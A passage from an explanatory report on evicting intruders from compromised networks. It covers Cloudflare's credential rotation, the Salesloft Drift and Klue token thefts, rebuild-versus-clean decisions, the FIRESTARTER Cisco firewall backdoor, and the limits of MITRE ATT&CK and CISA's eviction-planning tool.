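At 15:58 on November 23, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Security staff disabled the account at 16:35, then found and disabled the invented employee's account at 17:23. At 21:31 they blocked the intruder's known internet addresses. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, more than 17 hours after both accounts had been disabled. The intruder probably still had access through Sliver, which staff removed at 11:59.

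Cloudflare replaced credentials twice. After the Okta breach, it replaced all but four of the leaked credentials. After the November intrusion, it replaced every credential in its production systems, more than 5,000, whether or not anyone had reason to think they were stolen.

The second round was part of a project that occupied much of Cloudflare's technical staff from November 27 to January 5. They examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder and reinstalled every machine in the global network. They searched tickets and source code for forgotten secrets, and deleted recordings of browser sessions from the wiki in case they contained tokens. Cloudflare also returned the São Paulo equipment to its manufacturers, who found nothing, and then replaced it anyway. CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

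Much of this was a precaution, since the evidence showed that the intruder had reached only the Atlassian system, the server it ran on and the isolated Amazon environment. But the intruder had been studying how the global network worked, and Cloudflare worried that its logs might not show everything. Replacing the four missed credentials in October would have taken far less work.

### Tokens stolen from a supplier

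In August 2025 Cloudflare lost data again, this time through a supplier's OAuth tokens. It used Drift, a website chatbot from Salesloft, and had connected it to Salesforce, where it kept customer records and support tickets. Drift held tokens that gave it access to its customers' Salesforce data. Between August 8 and 18, an intruder used stolen copies of these tokens to export data from one company after another, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen, an analyst at Google, as saying that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

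The victims' passwords and two-factor checks did not stop the intruder, who was using access that the companies had granted to Drift. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) says that activity in token thefts of this kind often looked like normal traffic between applications and did not produce the usual warning signs of a suspicious login.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant on August 12, spent several days working out what was there, and on August 17 copied the text of its support tickets in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens for Salesforce on August 20. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23.

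The cancelled tokens could no longer open Salesforce, but the stolen data contained other credentials, and Larsen and colleagues believe these were the main target. The intruder searched it for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data-storage service. Every working key in a support ticket was a possible foothold somewhere else, so the victims had much more to revoke than one connection:

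- Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, cancelled its credentials and removed all Salesloft software, including browser extensions.
- It disconnected every other outside application from Salesforce and reconnected each one with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly.
- It searched the stolen tickets for its own credentials and found 104 API tokens, which let programs use Cloudflare's services. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.
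- Its customers had to replace any password, key or token they had ever pasted into a support ticket.

Zscaler, a security company, similarly cancelled its Drift connection and replaced API tokens, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Salesloft also underestimated the damage at first, indicating that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On August 28 Google confirmed that the intruder had stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on August 9 to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as stolen. Companies that had dealt only with their Salesforce connection on August 20 had to deal with their other connections too.

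A similar theft took place in June 2026 at Klue, which sells information about companies' competitors. An intruder added code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems, and the code collected the customers' tokens. More than a dozen organisations, including Huntress and several other security companies, confirmed they were affected, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. FINRA told its members to cancel and replace the tokens connected with Klue and to end any active sessions. Salesforce alerted Klue on June 12, and Klue replaced its OAuth credentials that day. Salesforce disabled the connection for every customer on June 17, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

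Accounts of how the intruder got in differ. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) attributes the break-in to a previously compromised access token for GitHub, where Klue keeps its code, and says CrowdStrike could not find out how the intruder had obtained it. Huntress's account, as reported in Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, cites a long-dormant credential that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned. The two accounts could describe different steps of the same break-in.

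If Huntress is right, Klue had overlooked a credential that still worked, as Cloudflare did in 2023. Klue has since banned personal access tokens for GitHub and moved to other methods, including short-lived credentials that expire automatically.

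## Is it safer to rebuild a compromised system than to clean it?

Rebuilding a compromised system means wiping it and reinstalling it from a trusted source. This is usually safer than cleaning when an intruder has had full control of the machine, because it also removes footholds that nobody has found. Cleaning removes only the malicious programs and extra accounts that staff have found. Cloudflare reinstalled every machine in its global network as a precaution, but most organisations only clean theirs. Rebuilding costs more than cleaning, and it can fail too.

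### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

In a 2004 column titled *Help: I Got Hacked. Now What Do I Do?*, Jesper Johansson, then a security specialist at Microsoft, advised readers to "flatten and rebuild" a completely compromised Windows machine by reformatting the disk and reinstalling Windows and the applications. He argued that patching the machine or deleting known backdoors doesn't remove a backdoor that staff have missed, and that reinstalling Windows over the existing copy can leave the intruder's files on the disk. He also distrusted the machine's logs, which an intruder with full control can edit, and warned that the latest backup might be just as untrustworthy.

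He argues against relying on a virus scanner because an intruder can hide files from it. A scanner normally gets the list of files, and the contents of each one, from the operating system. An intruder with administrator rights can install a rootkit, which alters the part of the operating system that supplies this information. If the intruder's program is in a file called update.sys, the altered system leaves that file off the list, and the scanner finds nothing wrong. An administrator who opens the folder by hand sees the same false list.

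Staff can partly get around this by connecting the disk to a computer the intruder has never accessed. They would then see update.sys but would still have to recognise it as malicious. They would also miss a program that ran only in memory or was stored in the machine's firmware.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had made a more general argument 20 years earlier in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award. It concerns the compiler, the tool that turns the source code people write into a program a computer can run. Thompson described how to plant a backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code:

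1. He alters the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a password that only he knows.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this. So he adds another alteration, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. He installs the altered compiler and deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every new login program accepts the secret password. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the altered compiler does the recompiling. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they can't trust.

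The lecture supports rebuilding because it shows how little an inspection can prove. It also shows the limits of rebuilding, since a new system is only as trustworthy as the files and tools that staff use to build it.

### What cleaning has in its favour

Johansson's argument applies to machines that an intruder has completely taken over, but many infections never get that far. If an employee opens a malicious attachment under an ordinary account, the program can read her files and start whenever she logs in, but it can't alter the operating system unless it also exploits a flaw. A scan's results are much more credible in that case, and deleting the program may be enough.

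Rebuilding also takes time. Staff might reinstall a laptop in an hour or two, but a server that runs a warehouse may have years of undocumented settings. Some systems are practically impossible to reinstall, for instance because the supplier has gone out of business or the installation disks are lost. The owner of such a system can clean it, cut it off from everything it doesn't need and watch it closely, but should count the chance of a missed foothold as residual risk.

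The best argument for delaying a rebuild is that wiping a machine destroys evidence. Without it, the team may not learn how the intruder got in, and may rebuild the machine with the same hole. Huntress's client would have done this if it had reinstalled its server along with the faulty web page. Wiping can also erase clues to other compromised machines. For this reason, CISA's *ED 25-03*, the September 2025 emergency directive on Cisco firewalls, required agencies that found a compromised device to disconnect it from the network at once but leave it switched on. Teams can preserve the evidence by copying the disk and memory before wiping anything, which takes extra time but doesn't rule out a rebuild.

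### CISA's test for each machine

In its SolarWinds plan, CISA told agencies to reimage machines that the intruders had altered, but said this might not be necessary if the intruders had only accessed data and the machine showed no sign of alteration. This test can save a lot of work, and it is reasonable because opening documents on a file server with a stolen password changes the server less than installing a service on it.

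The test's weak point is the phrase "no sign of being altered". Most of the signs come from the machine's own logs, file dates and scan results, and an intruder with full control can falsify all of these. The test therefore works best against careless intruders, but CISA wrote it for agencies facing a very skilled group.

CISA partly made up for this in the same step by requiring agencies to treat credentials found on compromised machines as at risk, and any system later accessed from those accounts as compromised. But staff can identify those systems only if they still have a record of the access, and CISA did not say that all of them needed reimaging.

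It would be safer to base the decision to rebuild a machine on what rights the intruder had than on whether the machine looks altered. Anyone with administrator rights could have hidden a foothold, so a machine where the intruder had them needs a rebuild even if it looks untouched. If intruders had such rights on 300 untouched-looking machines, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a foothold, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Even with a 0.1% chance for each machine, it is about 26%. At two hours per machine, rebuilding all 300 would take one person 15 weeks. The figures are invented, but they show why skipping a rebuild can seem reasonable for one machine and still be a poor policy for hundreds.

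The stricter rule is expensive. It would require rebuilding practically every machine in the network if an intruder had stolen a domain administrator's password. An organisation that can't afford this could start with the domain controllers and the administrators' own computers, because an intruder who keeps a foothold there can compromise the other machines again.

### Backups that bring the intruder back

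Many organisations recover by restoring backups, which is quicker than reinstalling everything. *The Breach That Never Closed*, by At-Bay, a cyber-insurance company with its own response team, describes what can go wrong. At-Bay was helping a commercial real estate firm after an alert about possible data theft. While preparing to restore the firm's Active Directory, At-Bay's engineers found encrypted files from another attack about two years earlier.

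After that earlier attack, the outside firm that managed the company's IT had restored its systems from backups, and everyone considered the incident closed. Nobody had investigated how the attacker got in or checked that they had gone. At-Bay found that the attacker still had access. It also found the company named on a site where criminals list their victims, which the company had not known. This time the responders isolated the network from the internet, set up a separate clean one, and rebuilt Active Directory and every server and workstation from scratch.

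At-Bay's account is undated and advertises its monitoring service. It does not identify the foothold that survived, so the backups may not have contained it. The encrypted files suggest that the IT firm never restored or replaced some of the servers, and the foothold could have stayed on one of those. At-Bay also doesn't say whether the old attacker was behind the new alert. The case is good evidence that a business can run normally for two years on a network that an intruder can still enter, but weak evidence about how often restored backups bring a foothold back.

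Backups can contain footholds. Of the web shells Kaspersky discovered in 2025, 40% were in backups. Suppose an intruder breaks in on March 1 and launches ransomware on April 20, and the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days. Its oldest backup dates from March 21, so every copy could include the intruder's backdoor. The risk grows the longer an intruder stays, and spies using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM have typically remained in networks for more than a year.

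A safer method is to take only the data from the backup and reinstall the operating system and programs. But the line between data and programs is not always clear. A website's folder contains scripts as well as pages and images, so restoring it can bring back a web shell, which is also a script. Restoring an old copy of Active Directory is similarly risky, because it brings back every account the intruder had created before the copy was made, along with the passwords they had stolen.

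### Compromised installation files and firmware

A rebuild can also fail because the installation files are bad. Large organisations often reinstall computers from a stored master copy of the system, and if an intruder alters that copy, every machine rebuilt from it will have a foothold from the start. Staff can check the copy against a fingerprint published by the software's maker, preferably on a computer that was never part of the compromised network.

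Even that check can fail. An administrator who rebuilt an Orion server in April 2020 with the latest version from SolarWinds would have installed the backdoor. Comparing the file with the company's own copy would have shown no difference, because that copy had the backdoor too. This is close to the case Thompson described, in which the tool people trust to produce clean software adds the backdoor.

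Rebuilding can also fail if staff reinstall servers one at a time on the old network, because an intruder on a neighbouring machine can take over each new server with a password that still works. Rebuilding on a separate network, such as the one At-Bay's responders set up, prevents this.

Firmware implants are harder to remove. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malware that a Russian-linked espionage group had written into the chip that holds a computer's start-up code. Each time the computer started, LoJax put its program back into Windows, so reinstalling Windows or replacing the hard disk did not remove it. The owner had to rewrite the chip with clean firmware or replace the computer's main circuit board.

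Network devices have the same weakness. In its September 2025 directive, CISA warned that intruders were altering the read-only memory (ROM) of Cisco's ASA firewalls to keep their access. It said that Cisco's Firepower firewalls had a start-up check that would detect such tampering. On a Firepower device at a federal agency, the intruders used a method that did not depend on the ROM.

### FIRESTARTER on a federal firewall

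The malware on the agency's device was a backdoor called FIRESTARTER. CISA and its British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre, published their analysis on April 23, 2026, and Fixed Intel's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026) reproduces the text. CISA did not name the agency or the country behind the attack. Cisco's threat-research division, Talos, attributes the malware to a group it calls UAT-4356, which it had already linked to a state-sponsored espionage campaign against network devices in 2024.

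CISA thinks the intruders got in at the beginning of September 2025 through one or both of two flaws in the firewall's software, but it hasn't confirmed this. They first installed a tool called LINE VIPER, which let them bypass the login checks on the agency's virtual private network, the system that lets staff work remotely. They connected to it using accounts that nobody at the agency used any more. LINE VIPER also gave them the firewall's entire configuration, including administrators' credentials, certificates and private keys.

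The intruders added FIRESTARTER before September 25, the day CISA ordered agencies to patch the flaws. The compromised agency installed the patches, which closed the original way in but did not remove FIRESTARTER. In March 2026 the intruders used it to return and reinstall LINE VIPER without needing either flaw. CISA eventually noticed suspicious connections from the device during its routine monitoring of federal networks.

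FIRESTARTER survived because its authors made use of the restart that would normally clear a program from memory:

1. While the firewall is running, FIRESTARTER exists only in memory and has deleted its own file from the disk.
2. When someone restarts the device in the normal way, the operating system signals every program to close. The signal triggers FIRESTARTER to save a copy of itself under the name of a log file and to add commands to a list that the device runs when it starts.
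3. The device starts again, and the commands put the copy back in place and run it.
4. FIRESTARTER restores the original list, complete with its old date, and deletes the copy.

Once running, FIRESTARTER attaches itself to LINA, the firewall's main program, and checks incoming remote-access requests for a secret string. If a request contains the string, the malware runs the code the intruders sent with it. Other requests go through as usual. Updating a firewall normally involves a restart, so the agency probably triggered the malware's survival routine when it installed the patches.

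This behaviour also shows the weakness of CISA's 2021 test. Between restarts, someone examining the firewall's disk could find an unaltered start-up list with the right date and no malicious file. The evidence was in memory, so CISA now relies mainly on core dumps, which are copies of a device's memory.

In September CISA had asked for core dumps only from internet-facing ASA hardware, and had told agencies to go straight to updating Firepower devices that ran Cisco's newer software. According to CISA's *04/23/2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), a record of a call with state and local security staff, nobody had a way to detect FIRESTARTER then, so an agency that did more would not have found it either. CISA told anyone whose device had ever had the flaws to repeat the check, even if the first result was clean and they had since patched.

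### The orders of April 2026

CISA revised its directive on the day it published the analysis. SecurityWeek's *US Federal Agency’s Cisco Firewall Infected With ‘Firestarter’ Backdoor* (2026) and The Record's *CISA* (2026) give the main deadlines for civilian federal agencies:

| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| April 24 | Send CISA core dumps from the affected models, and install Cisco's updates if the devices were clean |
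| April 30 | Hard-reset the devices by cutting off their power |
| May 1 | Give CISA an inventory of their Firepower devices |

CISA itself had to report on the campaign to the National Cyber Director and other White House officials by August 1.

The analysis warns agencies not to unplug a device unless CISA tells them to, which seems to contradict the April 30 deadline. The order of the steps probably explains this. Cutting the power erases memory that investigators need, so agencies had to copy it first. An agency with a confirmed infection then had to wait for instructions. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, put the steps in the same order for its providers. They had to look for signs of compromise, install the updates if they found none, and then unplug the devices by April 29, since restarting them would not remove the malware.

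Staff can easily get a hard reset wrong. They have to pull out every power cable while the device is running, including the one to any backup power supply, and wait a minute before plugging it in again. If they switched the device off first, the reset would fail, because the shutdown prompts FIRESTARTER to save itself. On the call, one participant asked whether CISA wanted staff to crash a working firewall, and CISA confirmed that it did. Organisations with a pair of firewalls could unplug one at a time to avoid an outage.

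### Does reinstalling the firewall remove FIRESTARTER?

Accounts of the case differ on the remedy. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, writes that unplugging the device is the only way to remove FIRESTARTER. The National Law Review's *CISA Warning* (2026) reports that both CISA and Cisco recommend wiping and reimaging. The original documents mostly resolve the difference.

In the analysis, CISA does call unplugging "the only method to remove FIRESTARTER's persistence from a device". It does not itself advise reimaging and refers readers to Cisco for remediation, so the National Law Review credits CISA with Cisco's recommendation. Cisco's advisory (2026) strongly recommends reimaging the device with a fixed release "to fully remove the persistence mechanism". Cisco agrees that cutting the power removes the implant, but lists this as an alternative it does not recommend, because a sudden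 loss of power can corrupt the disk and the device may not start again.

| Action | Does it remove FIRESTARTER? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the September 2025 patches | No | They close the flaws but leave the malware in place |
| Restarting or shutting down by command | No | The closing signal triggers the malware to save a copy |
| Killing the malware's process by force, then restarting | Yes, on some devices, according to Cisco Talos | A forced kill gives the program no signal that it can act on |
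| Pulling out every power cable | Yes, according to CISA and Cisco | The malware has no time to save a copy |
| Reimaging with a fixed release | Yes, according to Cisco | It replaces the operating system that holds the start-up list |

CISA's word "only" is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover reimaging. It makes more sense as a comparison with restarting and patching, which administrators would otherwise try. Cisco built the devices and contributed to CISA's analysis, and it kept its recommendation through three later revisions of the advisory, the last on May 19. But no independent test of reimaging against FIRESTARTER seems to be public, so the conclusion rests on Cisco's word and on how the malware works.

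Reimaging has to reach the layer that holds the foothold. FIRESTARTER's start-up commands are in FXOS, the base operating system beneath the firewall software, so reinstalling only the firewall software might leave them there. For two of the affected product lines, Cisco refers customers to instructions for a complete reimage of FXOS.

Pulling the plug and reimaging both work against FIRESTARTER, but pulling the plug is a form of cleaning that deals with one known implant. If the intruders also left something undiscovered, such as an altered setting on the disk, it will still be there when the power returns. Reimaging would probably remove that too, which is a good reason to do both on a device with a confirmed infection, after copying its memory.

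Detection is also unreliable, which favours reimaging. Cisco's quick check looks for a process called lina_cs, but the intruders can change the name. The check can also give false positives, because Cisco's own software has a legitimate process with that name, which sometimes gets stuck and appears in the results.

Neither cleaning nor rebuilding a firewall makes its secrets safe again. The intruders could read every password, certificate and key on the agency's device, and they can use copies wherever they still work. Cisco tells customers with a confirmed compromise to distrust the whole configuration, set it up again and generate new certificates and keys. An administrator who reimages a firewall and then loads last month's saved configuration would make the stolen credentials work again.

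### Barracuda's decision to replace the hardware

In 2023 Barracuda Networks went further than Cisco and told customers to get rid of their devices. Spies had been exploiting a flaw in its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that scans an organisation's incoming mail, since October 2022. Barracuda discovered this in May 2023 and quickly sent out patches. On June 6, however, it told customers with affected appliances to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed, and offered free replacements.

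Mandiant, a security company that Barracuda had hired to investigate, explained the decision. Barracuda could have reinstalled the software from a recovery partition, a reserved part of each appliance's disk that holds a clean copy. But it lacked full visibility into every compromised appliance and could not be sure that the intruders had left that partition alone. Cisco's customers could download a fixed release from Cisco rather than rely on a copy stored on the compromised device, which may be why Cisco considered reimaging enough.

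Replacing the hardware costs more than reimaging it, and customers had to keep their mail flowing in the meantime. Barracuda bore part of the cost, which most makers of large firewalls would be reluctant to do. Replacement may have been unnecessary for many appliances, since the evidence did not show that the intruders had altered every recovery partition. But Barracuda could not tell remotely which appliances were safe, and a mistake could have let spies keep reading a customer's mail.

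Even replacing the hardware was not always enough. In *Diving Deep into UNC4841 Operations Following Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Remediation* (2023), Mandiant reported that the intruders had hidden a backdoor called DEPTHCHARGE in the configuration database of appliances belonging to some high-priority victims. Customers who exported the settings from an old appliance and loaded them onto its replacement could have infected the new one. Barracuda also told customers to change any credentials connected to the appliance, such as the login it used for Active Directory, because the intruders might already have copied them.

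## Can a catalogue of persistence techniques serve as a checklist?

A catalogue of persistence techniques can serve only partly as a checklist. It records where other intruders have kept footholds, so it is a good list of places to search. But searching them all can't show that a network is clean, because an intruder may use a method that nobody has reported. Few of Barracuda's customers, for example, would have thought to look for a backdoor in their appliance's saved settings.

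MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, maintains the best-known catalogue, ATT&CK. CISA has built an eviction-planning tool based on it.

### How MITRE builds the catalogue

MITRE ATT&CK sorts what intruders do into tactics and techniques. A tactic is a purpose, such as getting in, stealing passwords or keeping access. Persistence is the tactic of keeping access. A technique is a way of achieving a tactic's purpose, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. For example, Scheduled Task (T1053.005) is a sub-technique of Scheduled Task/Job (T1053).

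MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations", and each entry names groups and malware known to have used the technique. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) lists the malware Agent Tesla, which has used scheduled tasks for persistence. It also lists Sandworm Team, a Russian group that attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2022 and used scheduled tasks to launch a data-wiping program at a set time. Agent Tesla and Sandworm Team used the same feature for different purposes, so a technique can belong to several tactics.

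According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise section of the October 2026 version, which covers organisations' computers and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The release notes don't count persistence techniques separately. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023) has 19, and Y-Security's *TA0003 Persistence*, a copy of MITRE's page from April 2025, has 23. The current number is probably similar to the 2025 count.

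A team would need many more than 23 checks to cover the 23 items, however. One item, making a program start automatically at boot or login, has had 14 sub-techniques, which involve anything from the start-up folder to components of the printing system. A single sub-technique can also take many checks. Red Canary's *Scheduled Task* reports that the security company has about 35 automated detection rules for scheduled tasks.

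### CISA's tool for drafting a plan

CISA released the Eviction Strategies Tool on July 30, 2025 (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). According to CISA, MITRE developed it under contract. The tool has two parts. COUN7ER is a database of countermeasures, each a single action such as resetting one kind of password. Playbook-NG is a web application that selects the countermeasures matching an investigation's findings.

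CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* reports more than 100 finished COUN7ER entries. Each covers the purpose of an action, how to prepare for it, what it might break, how to carry it out and which other entries have a similar effect. CISA's *Add Additional Countermeasures* lists 152 entries, but many, such as the one on disabling Bluetooth, prevent or detect attacks rather than remove footholds.

To build a plan, an analyst selects the techniques found in the investigation. The tool adds the countermeasures CISA has linked to each one, along with a few general ones it puts in every new plan. The analyst then deletes whatever doesn't apply and exports the result. If someone reopens a saved plan, the tool adds any newer countermeasures for the techniques already in it.

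According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide*, the tool only picks out technique numbers from free text, although CISA advertises that defenders can also enter a description of what the intruder did. If an analyst pastes in an incident report that describes a forwarding rule without its technique number, the tool adds nothing to the plan. Analysts therefore have to match findings to techniques themselves, and any mistake carries over into the plan.

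When the tool was released, Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said that organisations had struggled to identify the right steps and put them in the right order. The tool mostly helps with identifying the steps. Analysts can group a plan by technique or by countermeasure, but neither view puts the actions in order, something CISA did for agencies after SolarWinds.

CISA distinguishes eradication, which focuses on removing technical traces, from eviction, which is a coordinated effort to remove a particular intruder and keep them out. By that distinction, an exported plan is mainly an eradication plan until staff decide on the order and timing of its steps.

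### A plan from three findings

Suppose a company's investigators find three things. A scheduled task on the finance director's laptop runs a script nobody recognises. A service principal that can read the company's mail has a secret nobody remembers adding. An unknown phone is registered for two-factor login on the director's account.

The first finding matches Scheduled Task. ATT&CK covers the added secret under Additional Cloud Credentials and the phone under Device Registration, both sub-techniques of Account Manipulation. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2022) records that APT29, MITRE's name for Dark Halo, registered its own device for two-factor login after guessing the password of a dormant account.

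The closest entries in COUN7ER are CISA's *Remove Suspicious Scheduled Tasks (CM0147)* (2025), *Remove Adversary Certificates and Rotate Secrets for Applications and Service Principals (CM0076)* (2025) and *Unenroll Suspicious Multifactor Authentication (MFA) Device from Microsoft User Account (CM0071)* (2025). The table matches these entries to the findings by subject. The tool might return more countermeasures for each technique.

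| Finding | Technique | Countermeasure | What staff do | Risk that CISA notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown scheduled task | Scheduled Task (T1053.005) | CM0147 | Compare the tasks with a list of valid ones, save evidence, delete the malicious task | Disrupting legitimate automation |
| Extra secret on a service principal | Additional Cloud Credentials (T1098.001) | CM0076 | Remove the intruder's credentials, replace the application's secrets, revoke refresh tokens | Applications that can no longer log in |
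| Unknown phone | Device Registration (T1098.005) | CM0071 | Change the password, remove the phone, register a new device | A period when the password alone is enough |

Each of the three countermeasures is sensible, but they affect one another. If staff change the director's password while the unknown script is still running on her laptop, the script might capture the new password. If they then remove the phone, the account could lack a second check for a while, and the intruder could log in with the password alone. Staff should therefore deal with the laptop first, but the entry on phones does not mention the state of the user's computer.

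CISA's advice on the order has varied. In CM0071 it tells administrators to change the password before removing the device, but the SolarWinds plan had agencies remove suspicious devices three steps before the general password change. Those agencies had already disconnected their networks, which probably made the order less important.

Deleting the task may not be enough either. CISA warns that attackers often have another process re-create deleted tasks, and it recommends turning on the Windows log that records new ones. Sandworm Team distributed its tasks in Ukraine through Group Policy, the Active Directory feature that applies settings to many machines. If this intruder had done the same, the task could return to the laptop, and other machines would have it too. COUN7ER has a separate entry on checking Group Policy, but the analyst would need a reason to add it.

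The extra secret may also affect other companies. CISA points out that if several organisations use a compromised application, the intruder can reach the data of all of them.

MITRE also publishes D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that COUN7ER cross-references. SPARTA's *Evict*, a page in a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, reproduces D3FEND's eviction category, which has three groups: removing files and emails, disabling or revoking credentials, and stopping programs. These groups are too general to serve as a plan, and the links between the two MITRE catalogues can suggest incomplete repairs. MITRE's *Device Registration* includes an inferred D3FEND link to account locking, because registering a device changes the user's account. Locking the account would keep the intruder out for a time, but the foothold would remain if staff later unlocked it without removing the registered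 device.

### Footholds that the plan omits

The same intruder might also have set up a rule to forward the director's mail, put a web shell on the company's website and changed the tenant's federation settings. COUN7ER has an entry for each of these, but nothing in the three findings points to them, so the entries probably wouldn't appear in the plan. An analyst can add them by hand, but only if someone suspects they are needed. Whether to reset the krbtgt password also depends on whether the intruder reached a domain controller, which the three findings don't show.

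The option to ignore countermeasures, which is meant to keep plans short, can create another gap. Once an analyst marks a countermeasure as ignored, the tool no longer adds it, even when a later finding calls for it. For example, a team might ignore the web-shell countermeasure in the first week because the website seems unaffected, then find a web shell in the third week. Adding the web-shell technique to the plan would not restore the countermeasure.

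CISA's templates partly solve the problem. According to CISA's *Create Playbook from a Template*, the template for the SolarWinds intrusions starts with 46 techniques and 58 countermeasures, and the one for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, starts with 37 techniques and 39 countermeasures. A team that finds one trace of Volt Typhoon can prepare for the group's other known methods. This helps only if the team has identified the group correctly and the group hasn't changed its methods.

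Two other templates, for organisations whose Active Directory an intruder has compromised, don't start from techniques. One lists 42 countermeasures, mainly for accounts and credentials, and the other has a more general list of 100. Both are closer to the SolarWinds approach of replacing credentials whether or not anyone has evidence of theft. But CISA intends staff to edit both templates to fit their network and the intruder's observed techniques. If they delete the countermeasures for techniques they haven't observed, the plan will again cover only what they found.

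### Methods that nobody has catalogued

MITRE can add a method only after somebody has noticed and described it, so the catalogue probably underrepresents the methods that are hardest to detect. Those methods are also the most likely to survive a clean-up.

Even known methods can take time to get their own entries in ATT&CK. MITRE created the Device Registration entry in March 2022, nearly ten months after CISA had told SolarWinds victims to remove suspicious devices. At most, a broader entry would have prompted a team working through ATT&CK in the summer of 2021 to check employees' phones.

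The catalogue's Enterprise section has grown from 203 techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2024) to 216 in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and 227 now. Some changes reorganise the list rather than reflect new kinds of attack. In April 2026, for instance, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into two (MITRE's *Updates*, 2026).

Lists that other people build on ATT&CK can fall behind it. A research centre linked to MITRE mapped the techniques in a late-2024 version to the US government's standard security controls. Open Security Architecture's *ATT&CK* compares the current catalogue with that mapping, which lacks 144 of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques, or about 20%. The mapping covers security controls in general rather than eviction, so the figure does not measure gaps in COUN7ER, but CISA has to keep COUN7ER up to date with the same changing catalogue.

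COUN7ER also appears to have gaps. None of its 152 entry titles mentions SharePoint machine keys or Cisco's ASA and Firepower firewalls, although CISA has issued warnings about both. General entries on updating firmware and installing security patches may apply to the firewalls, but patching did not remove FIRESTARTER from the federal agency's device. CISA does not guarantee that the database is complete.

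### Searching by technique or comparing with a baseline

Defenders can instead compare each system with a known-good baseline, a record of what should be on it, and investigate the differences. They don't have to know an intruder's method in advance, as long as it changes something the baseline covers. For example, an unfamiliar entry in a firewall's start-up list would stand out even if no catalogue described that kind of backdoor.

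A baseline also helps with methods the catalogue lists, because many of them use ordinary features of the system. The Center for Internet Security's *Abusing Scheduled Tasks with Living off the Land Attacks* cites a 2022 CrowdStrike estimate that 62% of attackers used tools or techniques of this kind. A search for scheduled tasks, for example, will mostly find legitimate ones. If 2,000 computers have 100 tasks each, a team has 200,000 to check. If 99.5% match the baseline, 1,000 remain, which a few analysts could read in a week. In CM0147, CISA tells staff to establish what each valid task does before they look for malicious ones, so its checklist also depends on a baseline.

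A trustworthy baseline for comparison is hard to get. A record of the network made last year won't expose footholds that an intruder planted two years ago, because it already includes them. A fresh installation of Windows avoids that problem but lacks the company's own software, so many harmless differences will show up. Staff can also compare similar machines and look for the odd one out, but a scheduled task that an intruder distributed through Group Policy would be on all of them and would look normal.

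For cloud applications, the nearest thing to a baseline may be the organisation's own records of approved changes. CISA notes that staff routinely replace application credentials because they expire, and that these records help to distinguish those replacements from an intruder's. A credential with no matching record deserves investigation, although an administrator may simply have forgotten to file one.

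The two methods would have performed differently on footholds from earlier cases:

| Foothold | Search by technique | Comparison with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Halo's scheduled tasks with Windows-like names | Finds them among many legitimate tasks | Finds them if the baseline predates the intrusion |
| Backdoor in SolarWinds' updates | Probably misses it until someone publishes its traces | Misses it if the baseline is SolarWinds' own copy |
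| FIRESTARTER between restarts | Misses it on the disk, but may find it in memory | Misses it unless the baseline covers memory |
| Copied SharePoint machine key | May find evidence of the theft, but not the copy | Misses it, because the server's key is unchanged |
| Web shell on a server missing from the inventory | Misses it | Misses it |

Neither method removes the need to replace any secret that the intruder could have read.

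### Tools that list start-up points

Both methods depend on tools that list what a system runs automatically. For Windows, CISA recommends Autoruns, a free Microsoft program that shows what starts at boot, at login or when other programs open. It also points to Windows Task Scheduler and its command-line equivalent. For cloud tenants, CISA suggests Sparrow, its own tool for finding changes to applications' permissions and credentials.

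In CM0147, CISA warns that intruders can hide a scheduled task from both Task Scheduler and the command-line tool by tampering with the task's security settings. It advises defenders to look for tasks whose security settings are empty or unusable. Comparing current tasks with a baseline would also miss a hidden task if the list of current tasks came from either of those tools.

Linux also has several places to check. Kaspersky's midsize client had a malicious cron job, but a tool that listed only cron jobs would miss other persistence methods in ATT&CK, such as background services, start-up scripts, files that run when a user opens a command window, and extra keys for remote login. COUN7ER also has an entry on malicious udev rules, which can run a program when Linux detects a device.

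A team should therefore find out which techniques its tools can detect before relying on an empty result. It can do this by creating harmless examples on a test machine and checking which ones the tools list. The team can then use ATT&CK to decide what else its baseline should record. The best time to record the baseline is after staff have rebuilt a machine from trusted files and before they reconnect it to the network.

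## How long do intruders stay, and how often do they return?

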